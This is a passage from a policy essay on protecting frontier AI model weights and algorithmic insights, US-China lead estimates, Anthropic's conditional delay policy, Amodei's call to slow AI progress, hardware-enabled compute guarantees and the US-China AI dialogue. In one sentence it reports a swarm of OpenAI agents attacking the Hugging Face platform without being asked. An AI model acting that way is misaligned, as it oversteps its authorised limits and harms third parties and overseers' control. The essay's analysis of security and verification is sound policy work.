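A follower still gains less from distillation than from theft. It needs a capable model of its own to train, learns only from the answers it collects, and has to wait until the leader offers the model to customers. A thief can take a model before its release. Covino and Delaney worry about this in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, and think companies can't protect their internal models without the government's help.

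The methods behind a model are even harder to protect than its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to techniques and design know-how. It reports that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year of progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 2^(12/8), or about 2.8.

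80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts America's advantage in AI computing power at roughly 16 to 1. If China obtained a full year of insights it would not otherwise have had, the effective ratio would fall to less than 6 to 1. China's real gain would be smaller, because Chinese researchers discover many of the same things themselves or read about them.

Stealing weights means copying an enormous file out of a datacenter, but an important insight may fit into a sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain insights. The experts they consulted thought that human routes were highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest. An employee can reveal an insight in casual conversation, at a conference, or by leaving it visible on a screen, and limiting the data that leaves a datacenter doesn't prevent such leaks.

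The main way to protect insights is to divide them up so that few people know everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of insight security to match the five for weights. They think a company can probably reach level 3 and still operate much like a normal company. Levels 4 and 5 may require shielded rooms, government-style vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication, and perhaps state help. They give the example of an organization that aims for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its insights. Someone who knew only the target for weights would overestimate how well that organization could protect its lead.

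Anthropic took a small step in this direction in July 2026. It had shared complete risk reports with all staff who held regular clearance, but it now promised access only to a group of at least 200 people. Mathur reports that the company also plans to move more of its research into secure environments.

Employees can also take insights with them when they change jobs, often without breaking any law. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, names two prominent researchers who returned to China from the United States: Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at Tencent. She argues that they are exceptions. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

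That is good evidence against a brain drain, but weaker evidence that secrets are safe, since one well-informed person may be enough to leak them. Shutting out researchers of Chinese origin would also deprive the United States of much of its talent. According to Qian, they made up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the country in 2025.

Some departures do involve theft. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI hardware and software, though he took documents rather than weights. Employees' moves between American companies also matter, because the leading companies are often only a few months apart.

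ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American companies closely. Following them includes distillation, spying and smuggling chips, but also reading blog posts and adopting methods that American companies have already proved. Nobody can observe what China would have achieved alone, and the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of stolen weights, so it can't show how valuable weight security is. It does suggest that a follower can catch up a good deal without the leader's weights.

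### Anthropic's promise to delay

Anthropic has explicitly made some of its caution depend on whether it thinks it is ahead. Its original policy required it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would take the lead.

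The replacement is in an appendix on competitors. In the July 2026 version, it applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. Such a model either could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or accompanies a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

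Anthropic promises to delay if it has a significant lead, or if every competitor at the same level has strong safety measures and its own are worse. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it makes no firm promise to delay if rivals are close behind and careless, which is the situation it feared when it rewrote the policy.

Under this rule, the company moves more slowly if it believes it has a lead, like the leader with a long lead in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The belief should also improve weight security. The argument Anthropic has to make follows its recommendations to the industry, which include roughly SL4 for models of this kind. Anthropic should wait for something like that protection if it thinks it is well ahead, but may proceed without it if it thinks a rival is close.

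If a theft went undetected, a rival could be running the stolen model while Anthropic kept delaying, convinced that nobody else was close. If Anthropic then discovered the theft, it could conclude that it had lost its significant lead. Its promise to delay would then lapse while someone else was using a system whose risks Anthropic had not yet contained.

The condition will also become harder to check as security improves, because Anthropic needs clear evidence about its competitors' unreleased models, and those competitors are trying to keep such information secret. Anthropic also doesn't define "significant", so a great deal depends on its executives' judgment.

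The policy has had some practical effect. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of it in November, shortly before selling shares to the public. The activation alone doesn't show that Anthropic had concluded it was significantly ahead.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei applied similar reasoning to whole countries. He called for slower improvement in AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

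He also thought the lead over China limited how far democracies could slow down. He warned, in a passage Qian quotes, that if they slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed "will pull ahead", so he wanted to keep the lead "as large as possible". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he asked policymakers not to sell China advanced chips and to stop smuggling and unauthorized distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted stronger protection against model theft.

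In November he estimated that American models were six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, a lead at most equal to the shorter of the delays he thought would help. His plan therefore depends on the lead growing or China slowing down too. A successful theft could eliminate much of the time he hoped to gain, so weight security matters more to his plan than to a plan for racing ahead.

Amodei also assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their pace if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk doubts this. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would wait about six months longer for new models to distill, and the gap might hardly change. But this argument holds only if the unreleased models stay secret, and a delay gives thieves more time to steal them.

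Anthropic's own delay in November used up relatively little of its lead over China, since six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months. It used up a much larger share of its lead over American competitors, some of whom may be only a few months behind. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company might extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

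### The same lead, used for opposite purposes

People who agree roughly on the size of the American lead disagree completely about what to do with it.

| Who | How they describe the lead | What they conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Generally six to 12 months | Slow down within that limit, and hold China back |
| David Sacks, quoted by 80,000 Hours | Six to nine months | "Every month counts", so keep moving |
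| ChinaTalk | Six to seven months | The United States could slow down without an agreement |

President Trump, whom Sacks advised on AI, has himself opposed slowing down because he thinks the United States must not lose its lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Anthropic has sometimes sounded similar. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, includes in a list of complaints about the company its remark that "you can't do safety from second place". In his November essay, Amodei said he thinks a company can do more to pull the rest of the industry toward safer practices if it is in front, but acknowledged that being in front also makes the whole field move faster.

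These arguments for speed come from fear of losing a lead, not from confidence that the lead is secure. Some may also be convenient for technology companies, which were using the same argument against regulation long before anyone worried much about model weights. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Mark Zuckerberg warning senators in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind China.

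A lead can also be a reason to put pressure on a rival. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* described America and its allies as competing "from a position of great strength" and urged them not to squander it. According to The Decoder, the paper gives two reasons why Chinese developers remain close: distillation and access to American computing power, including through smuggled chips. Neither involves stealing weights. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the lead to gain time for managing risks and to give Washington more leverage in negotiations.

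This pressure is economic and diplomatic, whereas critics of missile defense feared military coercion. It also doesn't depend on secure weights. Chhabra told the Senate that access to advanced chips was the most important factor the United States could control, and a government can restrict chip sales even if its companies' weights are easy to steal. If officials made threats only because they trusted the companies' security, the pressure would be closer to the coercion that critics thought missile defense would tempt its owner to try.

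### Does the record show overconfidence?

A developer or government is overconfident if it believes its weights are more secure, or its lead is longer, than the evidence at the time supports. To show that overconfidence was dangerous in the way the missile argument predicts, one would also need to find a risk that the developer or government took because of that belief.

The best-known misjudgment came before January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched recent American ones. LawAI writes that the United States had until then "appeared to be comfortably ahead". Some specialists were less surprised. Amodei told ChinaTalk soon afterwards that Anthropic had been following DeepSeek for more than a year. Even so, he had added one Chinese company to his count of those able to build models at or near the frontier, which had previously been three to five American companies.

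Some Americans had probably overrated their lead, but this doesn't seem to have come from trusting weight security, and it is hard to name a risk they took because of that mistake. The reaction to DeepSeek's R1 was alarm and calls for tighter chip controls.

Since then, estimates of the lead have been fairly consistent. Covino and Delaney cited experts who put China seven to 10 months behind, and 80,000 Hours puts it six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, even Moonshot says its strongest open model, Kimi K3, trails the best American ones overall. Amodei's upper figure of 12 months looks a little high, but his range as a whole isn't greatly inflated. These comparisons rely mostly on models that outsiders can test, so they would miss a stolen model that a government was using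 in secret.

Qian thinks the more common mistake is to underrate the lead. She asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. If she is right, weight security might lengthen the American lead without making anyone feel able to be more cautious.

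Developers haven't boasted about their security either. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its 2025 standard covers, declined to commit to reaching SL4 unilaterally, and later delayed a model partly because it wanted better protection. This evidence is all public, though, and a company may be more confident in private. The clearest test would be a theft that a developer discovered late, because its internal records would show how long it thought its lead was between the theft and the discovery, and how it acted on that belief.

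## How rivals read the protection of frontier models

Weight security can only alarm a rival that notices it and cares about it. Russia and China clearly noticed and cared about missile defense. Their officials protested against American interceptors for years, and Chinese experts discussed them in enough detail for Zhao to study their views. There seems to be no similar reaction to the protection of model weights. Chinese officials often accuse the United States of trying to hold back their country's AI, but they publicly complain about chips and about who may use the technology, and hardly mention how well American companies guard their weights.

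On November 12, 2026, a week before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the state-owned newspaper China Daily published *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial complaining that Washington promotes cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. Xi had warned more broadly in July that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and that its development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

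These complaints are about exclusion, and a company could resolve most of them by selling chips and services to China, however tightly it guarded its weights.

### The export rule on model weights

The nearest thing to an official Chinese comment on weights came in January 2025, when the Biden administration, in its last days, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework was mainly about chips but also placed the first American export controls on model weights. Companies would need a license to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with exceptions for close allies. The rule did not cover open models, whose weights anyone could download, or closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each strong open model from China would have loosened it a little.

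China's Commerce Ministry condemned the rule the same day. Its statement mentioned AI chips and "model parameters", another name for weights, and accused the United States of interfering in other countries' trade with China. The ministry was objecting to a legal restriction on trade, which does not protect weights from theft.

The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The United States kept restricting chips by other means, but Chinese officials have since had no comparable American rule on weights to complain about.

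Rivals' silence about the security of frontier models is weak evidence that they don't care about it. A government can openly object to a missile shield, because everyone accepts that it wants its missiles to get through. It can't object to better security for another country's AI models without seeming to admit that it hoped to steal them. Any real concern would be more likely to appear in secret documents, or in specialist writing that few foreigners read. Still, the claim that American security has convinced China it is shut out needs positive evidence, and there is little in public.

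### Closed services and accusations of copying

Chinese companies are more likely to notice when they lose access to a service. OpenAI began blocking software developers in China in 2024, and Anthropic barred companies with Chinese majority owners the following year. In 2026 some American developers also began to withhold their strongest systems from most American customers. According to Axios, OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model. The stated reason was to prevent misuse, not to compete with China, but the restriction still shuts out Chinese companies.

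American companies have mainly accused Chinese ones of distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. The fullest reply came that September, when the journal *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model. DeepSeek's researchers said R1 had not been trained on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, but they acknowledged that its underlying model had been trained on web pages, some of which would contain text written by other AI systems. None of the three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused in February 2026 seems to have replied in similar detail.

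If Anthropic is right, the three companies were getting millions of answers from a service that was supposed to be closed to them. If it is wrong, they built competitive models without much help from Claude. Neither case suggests that they had run out of options. But they may reasonably expect access to American models to become harder, since each accusation gives American developers a reason to check their customers more carefully.

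### What China has done so far

The clearest reaction to American restrictions has been China's effort to do without American chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced ones it could buy with a license. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he attributed this to China's attempt to build its own chips and added that it was "probably many years behind". He had an interest in making the American controls look successful. But a government that thought the next year would be decisive would presumably buy all the H200s it could, even if it disliked depending on them.

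The United States tightened the chip restrictions again just before the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a new rule required licenses for shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except those by companies headquartered in the United States. The administration announced the rule on November 16, and it took effect on November 19, the day the two presidents met.

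This resembles the step from moderate to near-complete weight security because it closed a gap in an existing barrier. China's Commerce Ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures. But Xi gave Trump an unusually warm welcome and told him they should keep disagreements from escalating. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, thought that China needed to stop the spiral of new export controls and that Trump was Xi's best option for doing so.

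China's first response was thus a protest, a threat of trade retaliation and a good deal of hospitality. This is only partly reassuring, because it covers just a few weeks and China can eventually replace foreign chips with its own. China also had leverage, since it could restrict exports of minerals that American industry needs. It would have less to offer in return for weaker security at an American laboratory, and could hardly ask for that anyway.

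Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their best models. Xi has encouraged this as a matter of foreign policy and proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries. Open models attract users abroad, and a company short of chips benefits when those users run the models on their own chips. A government that saw weights as the key to world domination would probably not let its companies give them away. But Alibaba kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed when it released it in 2025, and other companies might do the same once they have a model that rivals would want to steal.

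The Chinese authorities have been more protective of people. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, partly for fear that the travelers might reveal confidential information. Both countries therefore treat some AI knowledge as worth guarding. That might make American security look more ordinary to Beijing, or it might just mean that each side assumes the other is spying.

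### Is a follower a few months behind shut out?

In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Most leading Chinese models are open, so this also gives a rough idea of how far open models trail closed ones. In a separate estimate from October 2025, which included open models from all countries, Epoch found an average gap of about three months.

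At first sight, a follower three to seven months behind has little reason to feel excluded. It can legally download a model that is, for most purposes, about as good as the one the leader was selling three to seven months earlier.

However, how much a seven-month gap matters depends on how fast the technology is improving. Suppose, for illustration, that some measure of capability doubles every year. A follower seven months behind then has about 67 percent of the leader's capability. If the measure doubles every three months, the follower has only about 20 percent. A government that expects AI to speed up AI development could therefore be calm about a seven-month gap today and still fear the same gap two years from now.

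The estimates also compare only models that outsiders can test. If the leader's best unreleased model is four months ahead of its best public one, a measured gap of seven months means a true gap of 11. Restricted releases could make this error larger. If American companies held back their next models for six months, Chinese models would appear to catch up while the true gap stayed the same or grew. Strong security would make it harder for Chinese intelligence to find out whether the gap was actually closing.

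Access to advanced chips affects whether the follower expects to stay close. Trump suggested in November that the United States might let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials can conclude from repeated public statements like these that Washington wants China to stay behind, without examining how American laboratories protect their models.

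### Does China think it is in a race?

Whether a rival feels shut out also depends on what it is trying to reach. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. They find that, at least in public, it isn't obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to get there before the United States, and they don't see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies.

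Many Americans disagree. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist known for his work on wars between rising and established powers, expects AI to be at the center of the fiercest rivalry between such powers in history. Some Chinese evidence supports this side too. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that general AI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. DeepSeek has aimed for general AI from the start.

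Chinese companies and the Chinese government may have different ambitions. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life, with targets for how widely people use it. The plan and the lack of interest in H200 chips both fit Rendall and colleagues' view better than they fit the idea of a state-run race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues may still be wrong, because a government that was racing would have good reason to hide it. Their evidence also comes mostly from what China says and does in the open, which is where a race would be easiest to hide. It seems more likely that some Chinese companies are racing than that the Chinese state is.

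If that is right, weight security can't alarm Beijing much yet, since it protects something Beijing is not visibly pursuing. This could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story about a race takes hold. Security measures that now look like ordinary protection against theft could then look like preparation for dominance, even if companies had not changed them.

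They also point out that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race, since it loosened its export controls enough to let H200 chips into China. A Chinese analyst could read this as restraint or as the result of lobbying by Nvidia.

### Proving limits with hardware

Glaser and Fetter wanted to reassure Russia with a shield that physically couldn't reach Russian missiles. The closest equivalent for AI would be a developer that kept its weights secret but could prove it was respecting certain limits. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine how special hardware might make such proof possible. A small "guarantee processor" attached to each AI chip would produce verifiable claims about what the chip had done or would be able to do. For example, a country could show, without letting inspectors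 near the weights, that it had not used its chips for a forbidden training run.

Nobody has built such a system to the standard that rival governments would need. Each would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the design. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. One of their solutions uses two guarantee processors, one from each side, and locks the chip if their outputs differ. Neither side then has to trust the other's processor, but both still have to trust the enclosure around the device that compares the outputs. For this, they suggest putting one enclosure inside another, with each side making one.

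The system would also need inspectors in the factories, a register of chips and thorough tests of finished devices chosen at random. If inspectors test one device in a thousand and a cheat has tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of those is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Catching at least one is almost certain if the cheat has tampered with 10,000 devices, but the chance is only 0.1 percent if the cheat has tampered with one.

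Hardware guarantees are better at limiting training than at protecting weights. Someone who wants to train a forbidden model in secret has to tamper with a great many chips, but Aarne and Petrie say that extracting a powerful model may take only one. The two problems differ in much the same way as defending silos and defending cities. A shared hardware system could also give a thief a new way in if it had a flaw that both sides had overlooked.

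Trust may be the greater obstacle. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed building location tracking into exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained "backdoors". Nvidia denied it. Given this suspicion of a commercial chip, China would probably accept a guarantee processor only if it had helped design it. The United States might not accept the necessary oversight, since Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

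### Sharing access and safety research

The leader could instead make secure weights less alarming by letting its rival use the models. A country that can buy the benefits of a system has less reason to steal it. But customers can distill the models they use, so access that reassured a rival would probably also help it catch up. Partly for this reason, American companies have been restricting access. There is no good test of whether restoring it would reassure a rival.

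Some proposals go further and would place the most advanced work under an international agency or in a single shared project. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have controlled atomic energy. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on it, and Rendall and colleagues expect AI proposals to meet some of the same obstacles.

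They are more hopeful about sharing safety research because no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. They point to the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. This is the best historical evidence for any of the proposals. It shows that a country can help a rival handle a dangerous technology safely without sharing the technology itself.

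The comparison is imperfect because a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful, while a method for making a model follow instructions reliably may also make the model more useful. Sharing safety research also does little to reduce a rival's fear of falling behind. China might be glad to learn how to control a superintelligent system and still be alarmed if only the United States had one.

### The US-China dialogue

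The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described candid exchanges on the subject during trade negotiations in September. A few days later Trump hosted Xi in Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

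Bessent set out the American aims on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such talks could help each side understand what the other's companies are doing, but they don't directly address who is ahead or how long the lead will last.

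The incident channel could be useful if a laboratory discovered an intruder and couldn't tell theft from sabotage. But the intruder's government couldn't explain that it hadn't meant to damage anything without admitting to spying. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Existing channels have also failed when the two countries needed them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

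Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis comes. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but no second round followed.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the meeting included this. In Xinhua's account, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments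 put that in writing.

udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on November 27, but it is unclear whether it did. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will probably have to settle the fate of their tariff truce. Neither government seems to have proposed discussing the protection of model weights.
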